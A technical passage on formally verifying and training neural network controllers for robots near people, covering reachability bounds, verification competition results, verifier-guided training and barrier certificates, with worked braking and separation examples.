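A result of *violated* should come with a specific input that the user can run through the network. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.95 m/s, then d = 1.6 m would be a counterexample, because the command there is 1.0. An upper bound of 1.075 is not a counterexample, because the network may never output that value. Similarly, a robot may never enter a forbidden region even if its computed set of positions overlaps that region. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) explains that CORA deals with this by simulating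 random runs. If one breaks the rule, CORA recomputes that run with sound bounds before reporting a violation.

*Unknown* covers both a timeout and a bound that is too loose. For safety purposes, it counts as a failure to prove the property. The user can allow more time, use a tighter method, narrow the starting set, or retrain the network to get tighter bounds.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nnenum gave 58, and CORA and α,β-CROWN gave one each. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports a property as proved when its samples and searches find no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

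Even good verifiers can disagree. On 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT received credit for 17 counterexamples, so at least one of PyRAT's counterexamples must have been for a query that α,β-CROWN was credited with proving. This is probably because the rules allow for rounding by accepting a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001. For a property that protects a person, it makes sense to leave a margin larger than 0.0001 and to run a second, independent verifier.

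### Closing the loop

If π is the controller, f the model of the robot and its surroundings, and w a disturbance such as the person's movement, then the state x of the closed loop evolves as

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, π(xₖ), wₖ).

The verifier starts with R₀, the set of initial states, and computes a sequence of sets such that Rₖ₊₁ contains f(x, π(x), w) for every x in Rₖ and every permitted w. If none of these sets touches the forbidden region, the robot is safe for the number of steps computed. Tools for continuous time also enclose all the states between steps.

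A small loop shows how fast the slack in an over-approximation can grow. Let the controller update its command every 0.1 s as the arm approaches a person who stands still. For simplicity, the arm takes up each new speed at once, so

dₖ₊₁ = dₖ − 0.1u(dₖ).

Suppose the starting gap is between 1.0 m and 1.2 m. In this range u(d) = d − 0.5, so each step turns d into 0.9d + 0.05. The range of possible gaps therefore shrinks by 10% at every step, and the gap never falls below 0.5 m.

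A verifier that uses intervals first computes the range of the command, 0.5 to 0.7 m/s, then subtracts the resulting movement from the range of the gap. It combines the smallest gap with the highest speed, although the arm moves at that speed only when the gap is largest. The computed range for the next gap is 0.93 m to 1.15 m, whereas the true range is 0.95 m to 1.13 m. The computed range is 10% wider than before, when it should be 10% narrower. This repeats at every step because each calculation starts from the previous result. After 0.8 s the computed range is five times as wide as the true one. After 0.9 s its lower end drops to 0.497 m, and the verifier can no longer prove that the gap stays above 0.5 m.

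A zonotope would give the exact answer in this example, because the gap and the command share the same variable. Zonotopes become less precise on longer or more complicated runs. Every unstable unit adds a generator at every step, and the verifier loosens the bounds when it merges old generators to save memory. Nonlinear robot dynamics loosen them further. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to closed loops, limits this loosening by describing the robot's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval attached. It feeds the network's linear bounds into these models, so the command stays linked to the state that produced it.

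Some of the growth comes from real uncertainty that no better method of computation can remove. For example, a person who may walk at up to 1.6 m/s adds 0.16 m of uncertainty in each 0.1 s step.

### Finite and unlimited proofs

A proof that covers five seconds does not guarantee safety after that. Extending the horizon takes more computation and lets more error build up, so it cannot go on indefinitely. A proof for all future time instead shows that the system can never leave a set of safe states once it is inside. In the small loop, the gaps of at least 0.5 m form such a set. From a gap between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, the next gap is at least 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.5 m. From a larger gap, the arm advances only 0.1 m, which leaves at least 1.4 m. Every step that starts in the set therefore ends in it, so checking a single step is enough to cover all future time. This property is called forward invariance,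 and certificate functions extend it to systems whose safe sets are harder to guess.

A reachability tool can sometimes get the same result. If the set computed at some step lies inside the set from an earlier step, and neither the controller nor the limits on disturbances change over time, the robot can reach no new states after that. For example, starting from all gaps between 0.5 m and 1.2 m, the next set runs from 0.5 m to 1.13 m, so the verifier can stop after one step.

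These calculations run forward from the starting states, while backward reachability begins with the forbidden states and finds every earlier state that could lead to them. If the person may walk towards the arm at up to 1.6 m/s, any gap below about 0.68 m can fall below 0.5 m within one step, and any gap below about 0.88 m can do so within two.

Engineers who have not yet fixed the starting set X₀ can use a backward calculation to see which states to leave out. Bak and Tran used one to find failures in ACAS Xu. Over-approximation keeps a safety proof sound whether the calculation runs forward or backward. If the backward set is too large, it excludes some harmless starting states along with all the dangerous ones.

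### What the tools handled in 2026

The VNN-COMP competition tests verification tools on neural networks alone, without the robot. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks in its regular track, compared with eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of 3,373 queries with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. NNV settled 1,991, and CORA settled 1,776 but entered only about half of the benchmarks.

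Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It settled 3,108 queries with no recorded wrong answer, which is encouraging but does not prove that the program is sound.

Small controllers are now quick to check. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, have 300 neurons and five inputs each. On the first dozen queries in the published results, α,β-CROWN took less than 2.5 s per query, CORA took 2 to 7 s, and NNV took about 20 s on all but one.

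The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. Four tools proved most or all of the 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved anything about a stability benchmark whose network has 275 parameters, and those two settled all 80 of its queries. Stability conditions must hold throughout a region of states, which is much harder to prove than a property of small changes to one input. In a benchmark on indoor images for robots, for example, the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

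ARCH-COMP, the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, tests closed loops, and its controllers are far smaller. None has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. These are some of the results, with the computing time of each proof in seconds:

| System and number of state variables | Controller's layers | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance, 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
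| Mobile robot avoiding an obstacle, 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| The same robot, with a controller trained on sets | 2 of 64 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height, 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking, 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The choice of method can affect computing time more than the size of the system does. CROWN-Reach took nearly an hour on the quadrotor because it split the starting set into 1,024 boxes. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes (zonotopes with curved edges), took about half a minute. On the mobile robot, training the controller on sets of inputs cut CORA's time by a factor of about 180.

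In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states computed by CORA "explodes over time". JuliaReach produced a proof only after the range of starting velocities was halved. CORA also needed a smaller starting set for a pole balanced on a cart, with each dimension cut to 40% of its original width. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 s, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent updates loosen the bounds.

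A proof also depends on how often the controller updates in the model. A fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller updates continuously rather than at intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller failed its specification, although the other three tools had proved that it meets it when updating every 0.05 s.

The 2026 competition reused all 12 systems from 2025, and the returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as before, though JuliaReach became much faster on several. None of these systems is a robot arm beside a person. The closest to an arm is a double pendulum, which has two links. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved one of its controllers safe over a one-second horizon, CROWN-Reach in 67 s and JuliaReach in about 14 minutes. The car benchmark includes a second car, but that car brakes in one fixed way. A six-jointed arm alone has 12 state variables,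 as many as the quadrotor, and the model must also include a person who can move in many ways. With current tools, a direct proof for such an arm would probably need a small controller, a short horizon and a simplified model of the person.

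## Training a controller with the verifier in the loop

A verifier that runs only after training can reject a controller but not repair it, so engineers change a setting, retrain and hope the next network passes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, call this "design-then-verify" and propose "design-while-verify" instead, in which the verifier's results determine how training changes the weights. Researchers have built this feedback into training in four ways: penalising violations at sampled points, training on counterexamples that a verifier finds, penalising a bound that covers a whole set of inputs, and lengthening the verified horizon step by step.

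### Four training signals for one small controller

Suppose a controller commands the speed u = ReLU(m + b), where m is the measured gap to the person and b is an adjustable bias that starts at 0. The sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 m in either direction. For simplicity, assume the arm moves at exactly the commanded speed. The arm must either stand still or keep at least the separation distance S(v) = 0.26 + 0.42v + 0.1v² from the person, where v is the arm's speed.

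At a true gap of 0.3 m, a correct reading gives a speed of 0.3 m/s, which requires a gap of 0.395 m. If training penalises only this sample, gradient descent can stop once b reaches about −0.21, where the speed is 0.093 m/s, the required gap is 0.3 m and the penalty is zero. But the arm can still break the rule, because a reading 0.1 m too high gives a speed of 0.19 m/s, which requires a gap of 0.345 m.

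A verifier would report the reading of 0.4 m as a counterexample, and the engineers could add it to the training data. That works here because the highest reading always produces the highest speed. In a larger network, fixing one counterexample can break a case that was already safe, because the same weights affect both. For example, suppose a mobile robot passes between two people, and a bias shifts its path to the right. It clears the person on its left if the shift is at least 0.1 m, and the person on its right if the shift is at most 0.2 m. If each correction changes the shift by 0.25 m, the shift alternates between 0 and 0.25 m and never reaches a value that is safe for both people, such as 0.15 m. Chung and Kousik call this a "whack-a-mole" problem. Smaller corrections would solve it here, but with thousands of shared weights there may be no step size that works for every counterexample.

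Certified training penalises a bound on the controller's output over a range of readings, rather than its outputs at sampled readings. For the small controller, it computes an upper bound on the command for all readings from 0.2 to 0.4 m and trains the network to lower that bound. The penalty therefore covers unsampled readings too. However, a loose bound can penalise a controller that is already safe.

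All of this concerns a single decision, but a robot makes many in a row, and the bounds loosen with each one. Training can therefore begin with a horizon of one step, extend to two once the verifier has proved safety for one, and so on.

### Two gradient steps, then a full check

To train on the bound at a true gap of 0.3 m, let the loss be the worst violation that any reading can cause:

L(b) = max(0, S(ū) − 0.3),  with ū = ReLU(0.4 + b)

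While the loss is positive, its derivative with respect to b is 0.42 + 0.2ū. Two steps of gradient descent at a rate of 0.4 give these values:

| | b | Worst command ū (m/s) | Required gap S (m) | Violation (m) | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.144 | 0.50 |
| After one step | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.348 | 0.048 | 0.46 |
| After two steps | −0.384 | 0.016 | 0.267 | none | 0 |

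The arm pays for this with speed. At a measured gap of 1 m, the command has dropped from 1.0 to 0.616 m/s.

Training used only one gap, so the engineers still have to check all the others, here from 0 to 3 m. At a true gap d, the highest possible command is ReLU(d − 0.284), so the arm stands still up to 0.284 m. Beyond that, let x = d − 0.284 be the highest speed. The distance to spare is then

d − S(x) = 0.024 + 0.58x − 0.1x².

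This curve bends downwards, so its lowest value lies at one end of the range. The curve's value is 0.024 m where the arm starts to move and 0.86 m at a gap of 3 m, so the property holds at every gap in between.

An interval verifier cannot prove this over the whole range at once, because it combines the speed commanded at 3 m with a gap of zero. It succeeds with the range cut into eight pieces, at 0.28, 0.33, 0.44, 0.67, 1.09, 1.73 and 2.5 m. Between 0.28 and 0.33 m, for example, the highest command is 0.046 m/s, which requires a gap of just under 0.28 m.

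The full check can fail even when the training loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.32 instead of 0.4, two steps end at b = −0.31, and the required gap at the trained point is 0.299 m, which satisfies the rule. But at a true gap of 0.25 m, the arm may move at 0.04 m/s, which requires a gap of 0.277 m and so breaks the rule. The bias has to be −0.36 or lower for the property to hold at every gap up to 3 m. The proof doesn't cover larger gaps. This controller has no top speed, and beyond about 6.1 m it commands more than 5.8 m/s and breaks the rule again.

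### Learning from a verifier that has no gradient

The derivative was easy to find in this example, but many closed-loop verifiers are large programs that nobody can differentiate directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate the gradient from the verifier's outputs. They measure the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe region, counting any overlap as a negative distance, and measure progress towards the goal in a similar way. They run the verifier on two slightly altered controllers, with parameters θ + p and θ − p, and divide the difference in results by 2p. For the small controller at b = 0, changing b by 0.1 in each direction gives violations of 0.195 m and 0.095 m. The estimate is (0.195 − 0.095)/0.2 = 0.5, which matches the derivative in the table.

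They tested the method on a car that follows another and on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two variables. In the car-following task, a controller with two parameters converged after about 62 updates, and the verifier proved that the car kept its distance and reached its goal. For comparison, they trained a small network with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The network took about 13,600 updates and was safe in 99.8% of 500 simulated runs, but after about ten steps its computed reachable set grew too large for the verifier to prove anything.

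Training takes longer than one would expect from the number of updates, because every update includes calls to the verifier. For the oscillator, whose network had only two hidden neurons, each update took between 86 and 115 seconds, depending on how tight the bounds were, and training took well over an hour at either setting.

In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) use interval bounds to train a controller for a robot of any polygonal shape that moves on a plane among fixed obstacles. They divide the robot's safe states into cells, bound where the robot can be one step after leaving each cell, and add to the loss any overlap between that bound and the unsafe states. Between rounds of training, they split the cells that may lead to unsafe states and merge those that no longer need to be divided so finely, so most of the computation goes to states near obstacles.

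If some overlap remains, its size limits how far the robot can break the rule in one step from a state in the cells. Engineers could use this limit to decide how much clearance to add, but a robot that has left the cells may break the rule by more on the next step. If no overlap remains in any cell and every possible next state lies inside the cells, the one-step check proves forward invariance.

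### Penalising the size of the action set

Wendl and colleagues extended training on sets to reinforcement learning by modifying DDPG, an algorithm that trains two networks. The *actor* is the controller, and the *critic* estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. In ordinary training, the critic learns from the rewards, and the actor shifts towards actions for which the critic's estimates are higher.

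The set-based version replaces each observed state with a zonotope containing every reading within a distance ε of it. The actor turns this zonotope into a set of actions, and the simulated robot carries out the action at the centre. The critic turns the states and actions into a set of reward estimates. If c is the centre of that set, D its width and y the value the critic should have predicted, the critic's loss is

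E = ½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln D.

The squared term rewards accuracy and the logarithm rewards a narrow set, with η setting the balance.

Training then uses a *gradient set*, in which every point of the output set has its own gradient. For the actor, training moves the centre towards actions with a higher estimated reward, as in ordinary DDPG, and pulls the other points towards the centre. One version of the method uses gradient sets only for the actor. A second version also takes the width of the critic's output into account, which allows a spread of actions that hardly affects the reward.

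For a controller u = wm + b whose reading m may be wrong by 0.1, the action set has a width of 0.2|w|. The derivative of ln D is 1/w with respect to w and zero with respect to b, so the penalty makes the controller respond less to small changes in the reading but does not change b. The loss based on S(v), by contrast, lowered b until the arm obeyed the rule. Because a narrow set of actions can still lead into an obstacle, the reward must teach the controller to avoid it. In the mobile-robot task, the reward deducts an extra point for every step spent inside the obstacle. Wendl and colleagues accept that training alone guarantees nothing and that a verifier must still check the result.

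They compared the method with ordinary DDPG, three methods that train on adversarial attacks (individual misleading readings), and RORL, which smooths the controller's response to such attacks. The tasks were an inverted pendulum, a mobile robot that drives around an obstacle, and quadrotors that move in one or two dimensions. The controllers had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the team trained each one with five random seeds. For each controller, they computed a lower bound on the total reward by assuming that at every step the robot was in the reachable state farthest from its target.

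By this measure, the set-trained controllers could be verified for reading errors nine times as large as the others could in the best case across the tasks. The attack-trained controllers did better than ordinary DDPG under the attacks used to train them. They did no better once the bound covered every possible reading error, so resistance to known attacks was a poor guide to what a verifier could prove.

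Set training also helped verifiers that do not use zonotopes, as the mobile robot's competition times in the previous section showed. In the team's own tests, NNV verified the set-trained controller in 32 minutes but could not verify the ordinary one.

The extra training time was small for simple robots but much larger for a complex one, as these times in seconds per ten training epochs show:

| Task | Ordinary DDPG | Attack-based methods | Sets in actor only | Sets in actor and critic |
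|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional quadrotor | 1.6 | 2.0 to 2.1 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Pendulum | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Mobile robot | 2.4 | 2.8 to 2.9 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Hopper | 45 | 59 to 134 | 344 | not given |

The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and the team ran it on a different computer, so its times are comparable only with each other. Training with sets in the actor alone took less than twice as long as ordinary DDPG on the three small tasks but almost eight times as long on the hopper. The team knew of no tool that could compute reachable sets for the hopper, so the only evidence of robustness on that task comes from simulated attacks and random noise.

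### Scaling the input set until it is safe

Chung and Kousik build the forbidden region into the loss. They compute the network's exact output set as a hybrid zonotope, then scale the input set up or down. Let r* be the smallest scale at which some output touches the forbidden region. The original input set is safe exactly when r* is greater than 1, so the loss is 1 − r*.

For the small controller at a gap of 0.3 m, any command above 0.093 m/s is forbidden. With b = −0.25, every command is safe only if the range of sensor error shrinks to 43% of its size, so the loss is 0.57. With b = −0.384, every command stays safe until the range grows to 177% of its size, so the loss is −0.77. The loss therefore shows how far the controller is from safety, unlike a verifier's yes-or-no result.

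Computing r* exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose solution often stays the same when the weights change slightly and so gives no useful gradient. Chung and Kousik let the two-valued variables take any value in between, add a smoothing term and differentiate the solution of this easier problem. They use the approximation only to train the network and run an exact check on the original problem every five iterations, so an error in the approximate gradient can waste training time but cannot produce a false proof.

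To measure the cost, they took networks with two inputs and two outputs and trained each one until its outputs left a forbidden square:

| Hidden neurons | Iterations | Training time per iteration (s) | Time per exact check (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.026 | 2.8 |
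| 120 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.10 | 11 |
| 240 in one layer | 5 | 11.9 | 0.32 | 48 |
| 240 in two layers | 5 | 11.8 | 0.42 | 47 |
| 240 in three layers | 5 | 11.8 | 1.4 | 49 |

An earlier method from the same group took 1,598 seconds for 20 neurons and did not finish for 30. In the new method, computing the gradient takes 98% of the training time at 240 neurons. The exact check takes at most 2%, although its worst-case running time grows exponentially. Doubling the network from 120 to 240 neurons made each iteration take about ten times as long. If the time grew tenfold again, an iteration at 480 neurons would take about two minutes. Each row comes from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

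Chung and Kousik then trained a controller for a double integrator, a system in which the controller sets an object's acceleration and the state is the object's position and velocity. The safe region was not convex, so a straight line between two safe states could pass through unsafe ones. They treated everything outside this region as forbidden and trained until every possible next state lay inside it. Training the controller, which had three hidden neurons, took 625 iterations, or about 13 seconds. The proof covers all future time because the region is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside it.

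In the other demonstration, a car drifts sideways into a parallel parking space. Its dynamics are hard to write down, so one network learned from data how the car moves during each manoeuvre, and another learned to choose the manoeuvre from the starting position. After 80 iterations, which took about 14 seconds, the exact check confirmed that every predicted path from the starting set avoided the obstacles and ended in the goal.

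This result depends on how accurately the first network predicts the car's motion. Chung and Kousik compared its predictions with the observed motion in sampled manoeuvres and enlarged the obstacles by the largest error. The error in an unsampled manoeuvre could be larger, so the guarantee for the car is partly statistical, even though the check of the networks is exact. If the samples were independent, the 3/n bound for clean trials would limit how often a larger error occurs, but not how large it could be.

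### Lengthening the verified horizon

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train for many control steps with a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. It works as follows:

1. Take a controller from ordinary safe reinforcement learning and divide the starting region into boxes.
2. For a horizon of k steps, bound where the robot can be after k steps from each box, and find the boxes whose bounds touch the unsafe region.
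3. Train on the usual loss plus a penalty for these boxes, until every bound is clear or the allowed number of attempts runs out.
4. Store any box whose bound came close to the unsafe region, keep it in the loss, and continue with k + 1 steps.

The penalty measures the overlap between the computed positions and the obstacle. If the obstacle occupies positions from 1.0 to 1.2 m and the computed positions run from 0.7 to 1.1 m, the penalty is (1.1 − 1.0) × (1.2 − 0.7) = 0.05. It reaches zero once the computed range ends before 1.0 m. Keeping the stored boxes in the loss makes it less likely that training for step 30 will make step 10 unsafe.

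Differentiating through a long run takes a lot of memory, so Wu and colleagues split the run into shorter segments and use the bounds at the end of one as the starting box for the next. On a lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, this reduced the time for 20 training epochs from 186 to 25 seconds.

If some boxes remain unproved after the curriculum ends, the team groups them by the obstacle involved and trains a separate copy of the controller for each group. At run time, the robot looks up the controller that matches its starting state. This made a large difference for a quadrotor in three dimensions, where a single controller could be verified for only 74.7% of the starting region. The lookup depends on an accurate measurement of the starting state. Near the edge of a box, a measurement error could lead the robot to use a controller with no proof for its true state.

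The team compared the curriculum with five other methods of safe reinforcement learning. The verified horizon is the number of steps for which the verifier cleared the whole starting region:

| Task | Verified steps, curriculum | Verified steps, best other method | Reward, curriculum | Highest reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Vehicle, moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
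| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The other methods' shorter horizons are unsurprising, since these methods do not train on verified bounds. In lane following, they failed only in small parts of the starting region. With the best of them, 99.8% of the region was verified as safe for 80 steps, but the whole region for at most eight steps. The curriculum's reward was 44% lower than the best of the other methods in that task and 16% lower for the three-dimensional quadrotor, but close to or above the best in the other three tasks.

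These horizons are short in real time. The quadrotors act every 0.02 s, so 50 steps last one second and 15 steps last 0.3 s, about as long as the arm in the separation example takes to react and stop from 1 m/s. Beyond the verified horizon, the evidence is statistical. Wu and colleagues sampled ten million starting states for each task and found no violation in 500 steps. They acknowledge that a finite horizon gives a weaker guarantee than forward invariance, but they consider it more practical because invariance has been hard to achieve except in simple systems.

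The moving obstacles are much easier to avoid than people. Each is a small square that moves in a straight line at a constant speed, and the verifier is given its path in advance. A person could walk in any direction, so the forbidden region would grow at every step instead of only moving. The proofs also assume that a small neural network models the vehicle's dynamics exactly, without the allowance for model error that Chung and Kousik add for the drifting car.

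### Signs that training is failing

A controller that never moves satisfies many safety properties. In the small example, b = −3.1 keeps the arm still at every gap up to 3 m, so the loss is zero and the proof is trivial. Chung and Kousik note that a network can satisfy their condition by giving the same safe output for every input. Milder excess caution is harder to notice. Wendl and colleagues found that their most robust controller for the one-dimensional quadrotor reached its goal more slowly than the others. Engineers should therefore check the robot's speed or task reward alongside the proof.

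Bounds can also grow faster than training shrinks them. Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural network for car following, using reachable sets over 75 steps. The over-approximation became so large that changing the parameters might not change the computed set, which leaves the method without a gradient. They got around this by using a network for the first six steps, to avoid a collision, and then a linear controller for the next 50.

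The loop from the previous section, in which an arm approaches a person who stands still, shows how the two problems are connected. If the commanded speed rises by w for every metre of gap, interval bounds widen by a factor of 1 + 0.1w at each step. After 50 steps, they are about 117 times as wide with w = 1, and about 11 times as wide if training halves w. They stop widening only when w is zero, which means the controller ignores the person. If a controller becomes less responsive as its verified horizon lengthens, the engineers should try a tighter method of computing bounds or smaller starting boxes before training it further.

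Results can depend heavily on the settings. In the double-integrator problem, Chung and Kousik could not reach a safe controller when the learning rate was too high or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, a common variant that adapts its step sizes. The choice of which directions of the input set to scale also mattered. Wendl and colleagues used the same penalty weights in all tasks, but when they raised the weight on the critic's penalty from 0.01 to 1, training had difficulty converging. Lowering it below 0.01 also made verified performance worse.

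When training fails, it is hard to tell whether the settings are bad or the specification is impossible. Chung and Kousik's method cannot determine whether a problem has a solution, and there are regions that no controller can make forward invariant. If the engineers required the small arm to move at 0.1 m/s or more at a gap of 0.3 m, no value of b would work, because S(0.1) is 0.303 m before any sensor error. Training would fail at every learning rate, and the engineers would have to change the specification.

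## Training a controller together with a certificate function

The curriculum method of Wu and colleagues proved safety for at most 80 control steps, but a robot beside a workbench has to stay safe for as long as it runs. Engineers can prove safety for unlimited time with a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state of the closed loop. If this number satisfies a few inequalities throughout a region of states, they can conclude that the system is safe without simulating its future. The verifier checks each state on its own, so slack does not build up from one control step to the next. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, and researchers now often train a neural network to represent it.

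### Barrier, Lyapunov and control barrier functions

A *barrier function* B separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, require three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- dB/dt < 0 at every state where B(x) = 0.

The rate dB/dt equals ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f now gives the rate at which the state changes.

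To see why these conditions imply safety, suppose a run reached an unsafe state. B would start at or below zero and end above zero. Because B changes continuously, it would equal zero at some last moment and then stay positive until the unsafe state. But B is falling at that moment, so it cannot become positive immediately afterward, and no such run exists. The argument holds for runs of any length, provided the system stays in the region where the verifier checked the conditions, so this region should contain the whole safe set.

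A *Lyapunov function* V shows that a system settles at a target state, such as an arm's resting pose. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) requires V to shrink by at least a fixed fraction κ at every control step. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. An arm that converges can still hit someone on the way. However, if the verifier has confirmed that V falls throughout a region of the form V(x) ≤ ρ, the system cannot leave that region. If the region also contains every starting state and no unsafe state, then B = V − ρ is a barrier function.

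Barrier and Lyapunov functions describe a system whose controller is already fixed. A *control barrier function* h leaves the choice of action open. Like −B, it is zero or positive in the safe region, and at every state in that region some permitted action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The action may let h fall, but only slowly when h is close to zero. The inequality therefore gives the robot a rule for choosing actions, which run-time filters use to correct an unproved controller. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the best action is always an extreme one, such as full braking. Li and colleagues use this to reduce the check to a few actions per state.

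### A braking example

Suppose an arm moves towards a person who stands still. The gap is d metres and the arm's speed is v metres per second. The arm starts with a gap of at least 1 m and a speed of at most 2 m/s. A state is unsafe if the arm is moving and the gap is zero or less. The brakes act at once and slow the arm by 5 m/s². A candidate barrier is

B(d, v) = v²/8 + 0.1 − d,

and the controller brakes fully whenever B reaches zero. The term v²/8 is the stopping distance at a braking rate of 4 m/s², which leaves some margin.

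- *Starting states:* B is highest at 2 m/s and a gap of 1 m, where it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.4.
- *Unsafe states:* if d is zero or less, B is at least 0.1.
- *Motion:* the shrinking gap raises B by v per second, and braking lowers v²/8 by 1.25v per second. The total is dB/dt = −0.25v, which is negative while the arm moves.

The arm therefore never touches the person while it is moving. The motion condition does not have to hold at v = 0, because an arm at rest beside a person standing still stays safe.

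Now suppose a heavier workpiece reduces the braking to 3 m/s². Braking lowers v²/8 by only 0.75v per second, so dB/dt is +0.25v and the condition fails at every speed. At 2 m/s the danger is real. The arm starts to brake at a gap of 0.6 m but needs 0.67 m to stop, so it hits the person at about 0.63 m/s. At 1 m/s it starts to brake at 0.225 m and stops after 0.17 m without contact, although the condition fails there too. A failed condition means only that this candidate proves nothing, and another candidate may still work:

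| Braking (m/s²) | Candidate B | Highest B at the start | dB/dt under full braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | v²/8 + 0.1 − d | −0.4 | −0.25v | proof |
| 3 | v²/8 + 0.1 − d | −0.4 | +0.25v | motion condition fails |
| 3 | v²/5 + 0.1 − d | −0.1 | −0.2v | proof |
| 1 | v²/1.8 + 0.1 − d | +1.3 | −0.11v | starting condition fails |

If the robot could brake at no more than 1 m/s², no candidate could succeed, because stopping from 2 m/s would take 2 m and the gap might be only 1 m. The engineers would have to change the starting states.

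With the stronger brakes, h = −B is also a control barrier function. If α is 2 per second, the inequality limits the arm's acceleration to 8h/v − 4. At 1 m/s, the arm may accelerate at up to 2.2 m/s² when the gap is 1 m, but it must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more when the gap is 0.5 m. At 0.225 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, which is impossible with brakes limited to 3 m/s².

### The learning loop

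A robot with many state variables needs a more complicated function than this one. Training can produce the controller and the certificate together, with one network for each:

1. Train both networks on sampled states, with a penalty wherever a condition fails.
2. Let a verifier search the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and return to step 1.
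4. If it proves that no such state exists, stop.

Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. In the braking example with 3 m/s² brakes, the verifier might return the state with v = 2 m/s and d = 0.6 m, where B rises by 0.5 per second. Training would then lower the braking rate used in the barrier from 4 m/s² to just under 3 m/s², where the penalty disappears. But B would then barely fall, and a verifier with slightly loose bounds could not confirm the decrease.

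Zhao and colleagues trained a controller with five hidden neurons and a barrier network with ten on a grid of sampled states, then used a solver to check the barrier conditions over the whole region. If the check failed, they raised the tolerances in the loss so that the conditions had to hold with a margin, rather than returning the violating state to training. For a car that follows a straight path, the first pair of networks failed the check, and a pair trained with a tolerance of 0.01 on the motion condition passed.

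The team verified controllers for five small systems. Verifying them took 5 to 15 seconds for the three systems with two state variables (the car, a pendulum and an oscillator), 22 minutes for a bicycle with three state variables, and 101 minutes for an artificial system of the same size as the bicycle. Average training times ranged from 26 seconds to 15 minutes. The first verified car controller was safe, keeping the car within the permitted 5 units on either side of the path, but it let the car settle far from the path. A larger safety margin and extra loss terms for stability corrected this.

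The loop may never stop. A certificate may not exist, as with the 1 m/s² brakes, or the network may be too small to represent one. Fixing one violation can bring back another, as in the whack-a-mole problem that Chung and Kousik describe. The verifier can run out of time without finding a violation, so training has no new state to learn from. Li and colleagues add that the method often needs carefully chosen initial networks, and that the networks it produces can be hard to verify.

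Recent methods are designed to make the loop of training and searching for counterexamples more reliable. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) keeps its counterexamples in a buffer, so later training continues to penalise them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) first trains on states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region from which the system converges. It starts searching for counterexamples only once the controller and the Lyapunov function almost work.

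### Certified training with branch and bound

Certified training also works for certificates, because each condition states that an expression stays positive, or stays negative, over a region. Li and colleagues cover the region with boxes and penalise the verifier's bound in each. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the program splits the box and continues with the pieces. The loss can also include terms for counterexamples. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

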